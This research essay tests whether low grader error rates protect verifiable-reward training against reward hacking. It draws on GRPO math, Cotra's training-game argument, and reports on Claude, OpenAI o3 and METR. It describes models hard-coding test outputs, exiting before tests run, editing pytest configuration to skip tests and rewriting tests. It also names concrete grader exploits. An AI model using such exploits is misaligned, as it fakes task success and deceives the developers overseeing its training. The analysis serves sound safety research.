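# Grader loopholes in verifiable-reward training as a test of the error-rate argument

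## Training against automatic graders, and what counts as a grading error

Verifiable-reward training improves a language model by having a program, or sometimes a second model, check each answer and return a reward. Developers use it mostly for code and mathematics, where a machine can check the answers. An example from before the method had a name shows how it can go wrong. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google (2021) asked a language model for a function that decides whether a number is a Woodall number, a member of the sequence 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, 895 and so on. The prompt included three tests, which required the function to return True for 383 and False for 254 and 200. The model wrote a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else, which passes all three tests but is wrong about every other Woodall number. The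 researchers found such programs only very occasionally, and they used the tests to measure the model, not to train it. In verifiable-reward training, the same program would have earned the full reward.

According to the error-rate argument, a model gains from gaming its evaluator only where the evaluator is wrong, so it has little to gain if the evaluator is rarely wrong. Automatic graders are a good way to test this because researchers can count their mistakes by running stricter tests on the same programs or by comparing answers with a known solution. Researchers can seldom count human raters' mistakes, because much of what raters judge can only be checked against another person's judgment.

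### The training loop

*Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and the language model trains against those predictions. RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check. An answer that passes earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns nothing.

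In each training step, the software draws a batch of tasks, each with something to check against, such as a reference answer for a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a programming exercise. The model writes several attempts at each task, called rollouts, which differ because the model samples its words at random. The grader then gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. A mathematics grader typically extracts the final answer, often from a box that the prompt asks for, and compares it with the reference. A code grader runs the program on the tests. The software uses these rewards to compute a relative score for each rollout, called the advantage. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model is used for the next batch.

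Training with automatic graders can involve millions of graded answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, reports that each training step for the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. That is 512 graded answers per step, or about 5.3 million over the run's 10,400 steps.

DeepSeek computed the advantage with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that many later studies of grading errors also use. For a rollout with reward r,

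A = (r − m) / s

where m is the mean reward of all rollouts on the same task and s is their standard deviation. In words: how far this attempt did better or worse than the model's other attempts at the same task, in units of how much those attempts varied. Take eight rollouts of which the grader accepts one. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the accepted rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven others −0.38. If the grader accepts seven of the eight, each accepted rollout gets only 0.38. In general, when the grader accepts a share q of the group, an accepted rollout has the advantage √((1 − q)/q), which grows as acceptance becomes rarer. (With the sample standard deviation, which some studies prefer, the 2.65 becomes 2.47.) A success where nearly everything fails therefore counts seven times as much, in this example, as a success where nearly everything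 passes.

When all rollouts on a task receive the same reward, the numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes two common variants of the method: DAPO, which discards such groups, and Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by s. Without that division, the advantage of an accepted rollout is 1 − q, which is still larger when successes are rare (0.875 against 0.125 in the two cases above).

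The formula does not depend on why the grader returned a 1. Suppose seven honest attempts at a hard exercise fail and the eighth, which only lists the expected outputs, passes. The eighth gets the 2.65, and the update makes similar programs more likely. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

Developers nonetheless had reasons to trust automatic checks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* avoids learned reward models for its reasoning tasks, on the grounds that models learn to exploit them in long training runs. It uses them for general requests, where human preference is the standard, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, for the same reason. But *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), an earlier report, warns that some exercises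 have few test cases and incomplete coverage, which makes a pass or fail result alone a noisy signal.

### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

Calling a grade wrong requires a standard outside the grader. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical perfect grader. A false positive is an answer that the actual grader accepts and the perfect one would reject. A false negative is a correct answer that the actual grader rejects, as when a checker that compares text rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

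What counts as a grading error depends on what the designer wants to reward. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct final answer based on faulty reasoning is a true positive if only the answer matters, but a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. No perfect grader exists for code, so researchers check the original grader against a stricter one, which is more accurate but can still be wrong.

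In training, a false negative withholds reward from good work. A false positive rewards bad work, and when the grader accepts the same kind of wrong answer every time or nearly every time, the error becomes a loophole the model can use repeatedly to earn reward. Reward hacking means earning reward by satisfying the grader without doing the intended task, whether or not the model plans to cheat.

### Three kinds of exploit

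Wrong code reaches a reward by different routes, and the route affects whether anyone would notice.

Some wrong programs pass because the tests are weak. One exercise in MBPP, the collection of 974 short Python exercises from which the Woodall case comes, asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. Austin and colleagues found that every solution their best model produced for it deleted all occurrences instead. These solutions passed the three tests because none used a string with more than two copies of the character. For example, both methods turn "hello" into "heo" when removing l's. On "hellolloll", the correct result is "helollol", but the model's programs return "heoo". A reader would take such a program for a sincere attempt with a bug.

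The Woodall program uses special-casing, which means it returns the expected outputs for the known tests without attempting the problem. This requires knowing the tests, and MBPP prompts usually include all three tests for each exercise. Hidden tests catch a program that only lists the visible cases, but they catch an accidental bug only if one of them happens to trigger it. Special-casing was rare in 2021. When Austin and colleagues showed their model one test per exercise instead of three, it solved only three fewer problems, which suggests that it was mostly not working backwards from the tests.

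A model that tampers changes the check instead of working on the problem. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a reasoning model that, during training, was given access to a code repository and told to make all unit tests pass. The model proposed adding a few lines to a configuration file to make the testing software skip every test. The tests would never run, so no wrong answer would get past them. A researcher who collects finished programs and submits them to a sealed copy of the grader will therefore find the first two kinds of exploit but miss tampering. Gupta and Joshi accordingly list the model's access to its own grader as a separate source of error, alongside wrong reference answers, faulty extraction of the answer and defects in the checker.

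*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) mainly distinguishes natural false positives, which are wrong programs that look like honest attempts, from engineered exploits, which leave a visible trace in the code, such as a hard-coded test case or a rewritten evaluator. The distinction matters to a person reading the code, but both enter the GRPO formula as a reward of 1.

### Four meanings of "error rate"

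A statement that a grader is wrong 2 percent of the time can mean several things, and an imaginary suite of 100 tasks shows how much those meanings can differ. Each task's prompt includes its three tests. A model makes ten attempts at each task, producing 800 correct programs and 200 wrong ones. The wrong programs are spread across 40 tasks. The tests accept 12 of them, which come from 10 different tasks and contain only ordinary bugs. The tests also reject 8 correct programs, perhaps because they run too slowly. None of the 1,000 programs uses special-casing.

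The tests then misgrade 20 of the model's 1,000 current outputs, or 2 percent. They accept 12 of the 200 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 6 percent. On 10 percent of the tasks, they accept at least one wrong answer. Now a researcher writes and submits one special-casing program for each of the 100 tasks. All of them pass, so the acceptance rate of this exploit is 100 percent.

Next, suppose the tests stay the same but the model changes, so that it writes a special-casing program wherever it used to make a wrong attempt. Its correct attempts don't change.

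| What "error rate" means | Out of | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current outputs misgraded | 1,000 programs | 2% | 20.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 200 wrong programs | 6% | 100% |
| Tasks with an accepted wrong answer | 100 tasks | 10% | 40% |
| Special-casing programs accepted | 100 special-casing programs | 100% | 100% |

Only the last figure stayed constant, and it was the only one that helped predict the reward from special-casing. The others depend on both the grader and the particular set of answers it graded. A false-positive rate therefore means little without knowing which wrong answers it was measured on. Egashira and colleagues point out that the rate can also change during training as a model learns to trigger or avoid a grader's errors.

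The share of tasks also rises with the effort spent searching for wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the researcher's own special-casing programs count as accepted wrong answers, the figure in the toy suite is 100 percent from the start. The same happens in real audits, such as one that Gupta and Joshi cite of a benchmark built from software repairs. An automated attacker got a wrong repair past the tests on 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5 percent when it could keep trying.

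The error rate from a single experiment depends on the denominator. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built a deliberately faulty checker for arithmetic answers and ran it on sets of 200 answers, 120 of them wrong. On average, it accepted 83.2 percent of the wrong answers. Those mistakes were 49.8 percent of all 200 answers.

Real graders can also rank in opposite orders on two of these measures. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, examined judge models, which are language models that compare a mathematics answer with the reference and decide whether it is correct. One of them, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, had an accuracy of 0.979 before any training against it, but it accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as the answer to 63 percent of 471 problems. The older model from which its developers had fine-tuned it was less accurate, at 0.933, but accepted the brace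 on 13 percent.

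## The error-rate argument, premise by premise

The error-rate argument has no standard published form, so the version below is a reconstruction. It splits the argument into four premises, because evidence against one may not count against the others.

1. Gaming an evaluator pays only where the evaluator is wrong.
2. The extra reward from gaming is therefore about as large as the evaluator's error rate.
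3. A small extra reward produces little gaming, or produces it only late in training.
4. This remains true as models become more capable.

If all four premises hold, a developer who cuts a grader's error rate to one or two percent has little to fear from reward hacking.

### The closest published version

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, includes a question close to the error-rate argument. Its two characters, the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir, disagree about whether training on human ratings can produce an AI system that behaves as intended. Doomimir argues that because raters make mistakes, training pushes a model towards working out what earns the reward and away from the behavior the raters had in mind. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy, but asks why biased ratings wouldn't cause just "a small performance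 reduction".

Her evidence comes from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. A neural network can learn to read the digits even from training data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided that the correct label is still slightly more common than the most common wrong label. For example, if an image of a 7 has one correct label and twenty noisy ones spread evenly over the ten digits, it is labeled 7 three times and every other digit twice. 7 is then still the best guess, even though 86 percent of the labels are wrong.

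The example supports the error-rate argument less than it seems to. If an error rate of 86 percent can be harmless, the rate alone is a poor measure of the damage, and a much lower rate may do more harm when the errors are concentrated in one kind of input. Suppose every label is correct except that 7s with a bar through the stem are labeled 1. If one image in 200 shows a barred 7, the error rate is only 0.5 percent, but the network will learn to misread barred 7s. A classifier also doesn't influence which images it sees, whereas in verifiable-reward training the model writes the answers that the grader marks. An update can therefore lead the model to write more answers of the kind that the grader gets wrong.

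Simplicia also mentions a video game in which a trained player learned to run to the right-hand edge of each level because the coin it was supposed to collect had always been there. She considers this easy to fix, since placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes is enough to teach the player to go for the coin. But the example can also support Doomimir, because the two behaviors earned the same reward in all the other episodes, so the few in which they differed determined which one the player learned. A couple of percent of misgraded tasks might likewise teach an unintended behavior, at least where honest work and gaming otherwise earn the same reward.

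The dialogue leaves the matter open. Simplicia asks Doomimir whether he has empirical evidence. He replies that he does, but a mail carrier rings the doorbell before he can give it.

### The threshold argument

According to the threshold argument, the frequency of errors stops mattering once a model can predict them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a compact version in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He writes that human raters make regular, predictable errors, which a short description can capture. The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes the errors. A system that learned the ratings perfectly and maximized them would favor cases where raters go wrong, and Yudkowsky expects that to be lethal. His claim is about a perfect learner and a perfect maximizer,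 though, and no actual training run produces either. It doesn't address how rare an error would have to be for an ordinary run to miss it.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) gives a much more detailed version. In it, a company called Magma trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks. Most of the rewards depend on human judgment, but some come directly from an automatic score. Alex knows that it is a model in training, and it understands its evaluators at least as well as a college student who knows how a professor's political biases affect essay grades. Cotra argues that such a model would get the most reward by making its behavior look as desirable as possible and disregarding what the evaluators intend whenever that conflicts with the reward. She calls this "playing the training game". The model would still be honest whenever honesty led to more reward.

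Cotra argues against relying on errors being rare by comparing two strategies, straightforward honesty and the training game. Both earn the same reward wherever the evaluators judge correctly. Their rewards differ only where dishonesty would score higher and Alex could realize this, and there the training game earns more. Honesty therefore never earns more overall, and it earns as much only if the training data contain no such situation. Cotra thinks a few of them are enough to make the training game the better strategy overall. Cutting the error rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would shrink its lead but leave it ahead.

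Training may not find the strategy that earns the most reward. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters through many small changes, and it may settle on a strategy that earns slightly less. Cotra discusses a form of this objection that other people had put to her, that honesty may be an especially simple or natural strategy and training may favor it even if it earns somewhat less reward. She replies that it would be dangerous to bet on deep learning being powerful enough to produce a world-changing model, yet too weak to abandon nice behavior that "predictably and consistently gets less reward than a salient alternative". This reply is good when the alternative often earns more reward, but weaker when it does so on only one task in a thousand, because the model then has few chances to learn that the alternative exists.

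Cotra also doubts that better evaluators would remove the incentive. In the *Appendices* to her essay, she imagines sixth-graders checking what Alex tells third-graders, ninth-graders checking what it tells sixth-graders, and so on. The chain has to end with the best evaluators Magma can find, and Alex could act as if those people were judging every answer. It would then have no reason to tell lies that only a third-grader would believe, but it could still gain from lies that the best evaluators believe.

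She concedes more about variety among evaluators. If Alex can't predict whether a conservative or a liberal will grade an answer, it may often be less manipulative, because an answer slanted to please one could displease the other. She expects the effect to be limited, since Alex could infer who is grading and flattery works on nearly everyone. Still, she accepts that a model has less incentive to exploit an error when it can't predict where the error will occur.

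Automatic graders are a favorable case for the error-rate argument. Cotra expects that requiring a model to prove its claims would work well in areas like mathematics and physics, where demonstrations are unusually easy and decisive, and less well in policy or economics. If models game their graders even on mathematics and code, vague standards can't fully explain the gaming.

### How much reward gaming adds

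Premise 2 equates the extra reward from gaming with the error rate. A calculation using only the definitions in the previous section shows when the two are close. The calculation isn't taken from the literature.

Let s be the share of tasks that the model solves honestly, and f the share of its correct answers that the grader rejects. Let a be the share of unsolved tasks on which the model can reach a wrong answer that the grader accepts. Assume that the grader never accepts an honest failure, and that wherever the grader rejects a correct answer, the model can reach another answer that the grader accepts.

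An honest model earns the reward on the solved tasks whose answers the grader accepts, which is s(1 − f). A model that games wherever this helps earns the reward on all the solved tasks and on a share a of the others, which is s + (1 − s)a. The difference is

extra reward = s·f + (1 − s)·a

In words: the correct answers that the grader wrongly rejects, plus the failures that the model can turn into passes.

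| Situation | s | f | a | Honest reward | Reward with gaming | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves every task | 1 | 0.01 | any | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Model solves 60%, few exploits | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.594 | 0.608 | 0.014 |
| Model solves 60%, one exploit that works everywhere | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.594 | 1 | 0.406 |

The error-rate argument is about the first situation, where the model can already do the work and gaming can only recover the 1 percent of correct answers that the grader rejects. When the model solves 60 percent of the tasks and can exploit the grader on only 2 percent of the rest, the extra reward is still close to the error rates. It rises to 0.406 when one exploit works on every task, as special-casing does when the prompt includes all the tests.

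An audit of honest outputs wouldn't reveal the jump in extra reward. The grader wrongly rejects 0.6 percent of honest outputs and makes no other mistakes on them, whether there are few exploits or one that works everywhere. But the extra reward is 29 times as large with the exploit that works everywhere as with few exploits.

Premise 2 is therefore about right if the model solves nearly all its tasks or can reach very few exploits. But GRPO learns nothing from tasks the model always solves, so the useful tasks are mostly those the model sometimes fails. On those tasks, 1 − s is not small, and the extra reward depends mainly on a.

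Real graders accept some share h of honest failures, which lowers the extra reward to s·f + (1 − s)(a − h) because the model already collects part of it by accident. Before the model changed, the toy suite from the previous section had s = 0.8, f = 0.01 and h = 0.06, and special-casing made a = 1. The extra reward was therefore 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.196, although the tests misgraded only 2 percent of the programs.

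The formula gives the most that gaming could add, since it assumes the model games only where doing so raises its reward. A real model will sometimes misjudge. Suppose it tries to game the grader and earns nothing on a share e of the tasks where its honest answer would have passed. This lowers its reward by s(1 − f)e. For the model that solves every task, gaming no longer increases reward once e exceeds about 1 percent. For the model that solves 60 percent and has few exploits, the limit is about 2.4 percent. With an exploit that works everywhere there is no limit, because using it on a task the model could have solved still earns the reward.

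These limits show how the error-rate argument and the threshold argument can both hold. A low error rate protects a grader against models that can't tell well enough when gaming will work, and the lower the rate, the more accurate a model's judgment must be for it to gain by gaming. But as long as some reachable error remains, a model with good enough judgment does gain. The formula gives zero under Cotra's condition for a tie, which is that the training data contain no situation Alex could exploit.

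### Reward that the model never samples

A good reply to the figure of 0.406 is that an exploit affects training only if the model tries it. If no rollout on a task uses the exploit, the update is the same as if the exploit didn't exist. An exploit that a model writes once in 100 million attempts would probably never have appeared among the roughly 5.3 million graded answers of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. In that case it would not have influenced the model, however much reward it would have earned.

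Simplicia makes a related objection in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. She thinks Doomimir's account makes sense for a system that already reasons about how to reach its goals before its training begins, but she doesn't think language models are like that. Doomimir answers "For now", because he expects any system that does powerful cognitive work to rely on general-purpose search, which can be used to find whatever earns the reward.

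They disagree about how a model comes to try an exploit. A model that finds exploits only by accident will miss most of the rare ones, but one that understands testing software can work out an exploit from the task itself, such as the configuration change that OpenAI's model proposed to skip every test. It may need very few attempts, even if a random search would need millions.

A single success may also lead to more. Cotra's *Appendices* discuss security holes that would let Alex change its reward directly, for example by editing the record of its actions before evaluators see it. Such opportunities might be quite rare, but if Alex tried one even as an exploratory action, the reward would strengthen whatever inclination had led to the attempt. Cotra considers this more speculative than ordinary manipulation of evaluators, partly because people would punish it severely if they discovered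 it.

In verifiable-reward training, people may never check individual answers. GRPO gives extra weight to a success when the other rollouts on the same task fail, and that weight doesn't depend on how rare the exploit is across all tasks. A loophole that exists on 2 percent of the unsolved tasks adds little to the average reward, but the model receives the full reward each time it uses the loophole. One such update may not change the model's behavior much, so the exploit still has to turn up often enough for the updates to add up.

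Both sides can agree that an exploit the model can't reach has no effect, since Cotra's condition already counts only situations in which Alex could realize that dishonesty would increase its reward. The two sides disagree about how many exploits a capable model can reach.

The reply from reachability often saves the conclusion of the error-rate argument, but it replaces premise 2. On this reply, a grader is safe because the model training against it can reach few exploits, which the grader's error rate doesn't measure. A better measure is exposure, which combines how often the model produces an exploit before training with how often the grader accepts it. The value of *a* also depends on both the model and the grader, so a grader that is safe for one model may not be safe for the next.

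### What evidence would bear on each premise

**Premise 1: gaming increases reward only where the evaluator is wrong.** This is nearly true by definition. The exception is a model that interferes with the evaluation. In one of Cotra's examples, the model changes the rating software so that it records a thumbs-down as a thumbs-up. The evaluator's judgment is correct, but the reward is wrong. The premise still holds if "wrong" refers to the reward that the training software receives, but the error rate in premise 2 must then include such cases.

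Researchers can test the premise by regrading a trained model's answers with a stricter grader. The premise gains support if all the extra reward comes from wrong answers that the original grader accepted, or from correct work that it would have rejected. If some extra reward remains even when the original grader judges every finished answer correctly, that would count against the premise and would suggest that the model had interfered with the check.

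**Premise 2: the extra reward is about as large as the error rate.** This premise holds for a grader if its error rate on ordinary answers is close to the reward that a determined attacker can obtain from it without solving the tasks. The judge model that Lyu and colleagues examined is a counterexample, because it misgraded about 2 percent of the test answers but accepted a lone brace on 63 percent of problems. If a model solves 60 percent of similar problems, and the judge accepts a brace at the same rate on the other 40 percent, answering those with a brace would add 0.4 × 0.63, or about 0.25, to the average reward.

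That figure is the reward available, so the reachability reply applies, because a model that never writes a lone brace gets none of that reward. The stricter test for a particular training run is therefore whether the grader's error rate predicts the reward from exploits the model produces.

**Premise 3: a small extra reward produces little gaming, or produces it late.** The most direct test is to plant a loophole worth a known amount of extra reward in a grader, train a model against that grader, and record how often the model uses the loophole. Repeating the test with different amounts would show whether gaming grows in proportion to the extra reward. The results would support the premise if small loopholes remained mostly unused, and count against it if the model used a loophole worth one percent of the reward in nearly every answer where it could help.

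The words "or produces it late" need a limit, because otherwise no result could refute the premise. A model that starts gaming at step 5,000 is harmless in a run of 1,000 steps, but not in a run of 10,400, the length of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. For a fair test, researchers have to state the length of training in advance and report how often the model used the exploit before training. If the model never tries a loophole, they learn little about how it responds to reward.

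**Premise 4: this remains true as models become more capable.** A better model solves more of its tasks, so an exploit has fewer failures to turn into passes. Even with an exploit that works everywhere, raising s from 0.6 to 0.95 cuts the extra reward from 0.406 to about 0.06. But a better model may find exploits that a weaker one misses, which raises a. If developers replace solved tasks with harder ones, s falls again and only the increase in a remains.

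Researchers could test the premise by training models of increasing capability against the same grader, on tasks about equally hard for each model. The premise would gain support if the stronger models used no more of the loopholes than the weaker ones, and lose support if they found exploits the weaker ones had missed or kept finding new ones after researchers repaired the grader.

Cotra describes a more demanding kind of evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would first show that a model has some capability, such as recognizing the color red. They would then design a reward that favors using it and correctly predict that the trained model will do some other particular thing instead. For a grader, researchers could show that a model can describe a loophole when asked, reward it for using the loophole, and correctly predict that it won't. Cotra would want many such successes in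 different domains, because each would show that researchers understand a specific way in which training falls short of the highest reward. In 2022 she thought she would learn little from simple experiments on existing models, because those models lacked the creativity and the awareness of their own situation to play the training game.

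## What coding and reasoning models were reported to do in 2025

By 2025, developers were finding that their own coding and reasoning models gamed automatic graders during training. Whether these cases refute the error-rate argument depends on the share of tasks on which an exploit would have earned a reward, and on how often the models used it before and after training.

The rate at which a model special-cases can support or weaken the error-rate argument, depending on how often special-casing would have earned the reward. Suppose a trained model special-cases in 4 percent of its attempts. If special-casing would have earned the reward every time, the model did not use the loophole in 96 percent of its attempts, which would support the argument. If special-casing would have worked only in those 4 percent, the model used the loophole every time it could, which would count against the argument.

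### Exploits that work on every task

Some exploits act on the testing software, so they work on any exercise. OpenAI described two in March 2025, in the same work as the configuration-file example. A reasoning model being trained on coding tasks wrote programs that exited before the tests ran, and it also got the testing software to skip tests.

Testing software often runs the submitted code and the tests in a single process, which returns an exit code when it ends. By convention, 0 means that nothing went wrong. If the submitted code exits early with a 0, before the first test runs, a grader that reads only the exit code records a pass. Skipping tests exploits a similar gap, because a grader that checks only for failed tests doesn't find any among the skipped ones.

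The value of *a* in the previous section's formula is therefore close to 1 wherever the same testing software does the grading, as in the example where the extra reward was about 0.4. The grader's error rate on ordinary programs could still be tiny, because programmers trying to solve an exercise almost never end the process before the tests run. If OpenAI's grader was otherwise accurate, it combined a low error rate with a large extra reward, contrary to premise 2. The case has little bearing on premise 3, which is about small loopholes.

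In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic as independent evidence that models tampered with tests in production training environments. But they add that the true reward in such environments takes substantial resources to establish, depends on judgment and is accessible only through private infrastructure. Outside researchers therefore can't easily trace how the hacking spread or link it to particular training decisions.

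The Decoder's news report *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a study published in November 2025 in which Anthropic's researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat. The researchers therefore controlled how the model found out about the exploits. They were mainly interested in behavior that accompanied the cheating, such as feigned compliance with safety rules.

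*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a replication from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes two ways Anthropic supplied the knowledge. One was to put hints in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. The other was to train the model beforehand on documents, 1 percent of which described reward hacking.

A follow-up with a similar design, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), shows how specific such documents can be. Its researchers had a language model write them around seven facts, three of which describe particular exploits:

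- returning an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with;
- ending the program before the testing tool, pytest, reaches a check;
- using one of pytest's own configuration files to alter its reports.

For each fact, the language model proposed 50 kinds of document that might mention it and ten ideas for each kind, for a total of 3,500 ideas across all the facts. It then wrote the documents in full. Training on these documents exposes a model to many descriptions of the exploits before it attempts its first graded task.

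Such preparation raises the propensity, the rate at which a model tries an exploit before any reward has encouraged it. Anthropic's study therefore can't show that a model would have found the exploits in ordinary training without that help. Anthropic also used environments it knew were vulnerable, so the result doesn't indicate how common vulnerable tasks are in an ordinary training mix.

The hints may have mattered a good deal. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the open-source AI laboratory EleutherAI, describes many variations of reinforcement learning tried on open models. The models learned reward hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits.

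The loophole that Jose and Stastny report in their own experiment is about as large as possible. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so that a correct program would fail. Their system prompt hinted at two exploits that would still pass, an early exit and special-casing. With *f* and *a* both close to 1, the formula gives an extra reward of about 1 whatever the value of *s*, because an honest model earns almost nothing while a model that uses the exploits earns almost the full reward.

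Training lasted only 24 steps of four problems each. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was hacking in about 100 percent of its attempts by the end. In other runs it never learned to, even with the hints and the largest possible incentive, probably because too few rollouts passed. GRPO provides no learning signal from a task on which every rollout fails. When the model had first trained on documents that described the hacks and presented them as acceptable, it was hacking in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps.

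### Special-casing in the Claude models

A model can reuse the same early exit on every exercise, but special-casing requires it to hard-code each exercise's expected outputs. Special-casing can still work on nearly every task if the model sees all the tests.

Anthropic described how Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved in agentic coding, where the model edits files and runs tests itself, in its system card, a safety and testing document released with the model in February 2025. The model occasionally special-cased the tests and sometimes changed them to match its output, typically after several attempts at a general solution had failed. It often added a code comment marking the special case. Anthropic attributed the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

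With that sequence, a low error rate offers less protection against models that misjudge when to game. A model that first tries an honest solution and runs the tests doesn't have to guess where gaming will help, because it can wait until a test fails.

Anthropic says user testing missed the behavior because it was infrequent in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. When Anthropic examined the model's reasoning on 9,833 prompts drawn at random from a varied collection, it found no reward hacking.

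The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives no rate for special-casing in coding tasks. Anthropic published rates in May 2025, in the system card for its next models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* later added rates for Claude Opus 4.1.

| Share of attempts with reward hacking | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone tasks, by classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
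| Hack-prone tasks, by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | 78% | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| Impossible tasks, told not to hard-code | 80% | 7% | 19% | 18% |
| First training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The hack-prone tasks were difficult coding problems from Anthropic's training data. Anthropic chose them because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some tendency to game them, and it checked that each had a reasonable honest solution. The model's 44 percent hacking rate is therefore probably higher than its average on training problems, and the choice of tasks makes the newer models look better by comparison. Anthropic had also studied the older model's hacks to guide its countermeasures while training the new ones. The fall from 44 percent to 4 or 9 percent doesn't show that more capable models exploit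 loopholes less.

The classifier and the hidden tests disagree in opposite directions for different models, perhaps partly because they detect different faults. A program that special-cases one difficult test but is otherwise correct can pass the hidden tests, while a program with an accidental bug can fail them. Gabor and Lynch (2025) also compared these methods in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for reward hacking. They found that a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that hidden tests improved detection only minimally. They also observed explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.

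An honest model can't pass the impossible tasks, because each has an obstacle that Anthropic didn't mention to the model, such as a faulty test or a missing dependency. One task asked for a function that computes integrals. Its fourth test expected 0.152621 for an integral whose true value is about 0.8427, so the test rejected correct code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct solution, saw the test fail and then added hard-coded answers for all four tests, including the three sound ones. Claude Opus 4 multiplied its correct result by 0.152621/0.8427 and told the user that the expected value appeared to be wrong. When the instructions forbade hard-coding and asked the model to point out incorrect tests, Claude Opus 4 left its solution correct and reported the mistake, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still added a special case for the faulty test.

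These instructions cut the hacking rate of Claude Opus 4 from 51 to 19 percent. Anthropic first published the lower figure as 5 percent and later corrected it. A caption in the corrected system card still gives the reduction as more than ninefold, but the corrected figures make it about 2.7-fold.

The two training environments come closest to the situation the error-rate argument describes. Anthropic gives percentages for them but not the number of tasks, the share of tasks on which special-casing would have passed, or the models' rates before reinforcement learning. The 54 percent rate suggests a large loophole, since a small one would mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept special-casing where it earned no reward. The 4 percent rate in the other environment is ambiguous in the way described at the start of this section.

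Khalifa and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment, with a clearer denominator for the rate of cheating. They gave o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the puzzle file and the test file, so it could pass any task by rewriting the test to return True. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed. The model had cheated in about 1.2 percent of these, or roughly 187.

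Although the loophole was always open, the cheating rate was very low, partly because o4-mini solved nearly all the puzzles honestly. Khalifa and colleagues observed it cheating when it couldn't find a correct solution. In the roughly 590 attempts without an honest solution (187 cheats and about 400 rejected attempts), it cheated successfully almost a third of the time. The researchers weren't training o4-mini, so these figures measure its tendency to cheat, not its response to reward.

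### Low overall rates and high rates on single tasks

The most detailed 2025 counts of cheating come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents on software and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is mainly about o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, which METR evaluated before its release. o3 cheated in these evaluations even though cheating earned it no reward. METR treats this as evidence that the model had learned to cheat during training, where cheating was rewarded.

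METR used two task sets, RE-Bench, which covers AI research and engineering, and HCAST, which is broader. The counts below come from *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models*, the copy Kokotajlo (2025) posted on LessWrong.

| Task | Runs with reward hacking | All runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry (RE-Bench) | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest (RE-Bench) | 12 | 28 | 43% |
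| Optimize a Kernel (RE-Bench) | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| All of RE-Bench | 39 | 128 | 30% |
| Number List Steganography (HCAST) | 6 | 18 | 33% |
| File Recovery (HCAST) | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| All of HCAST | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |

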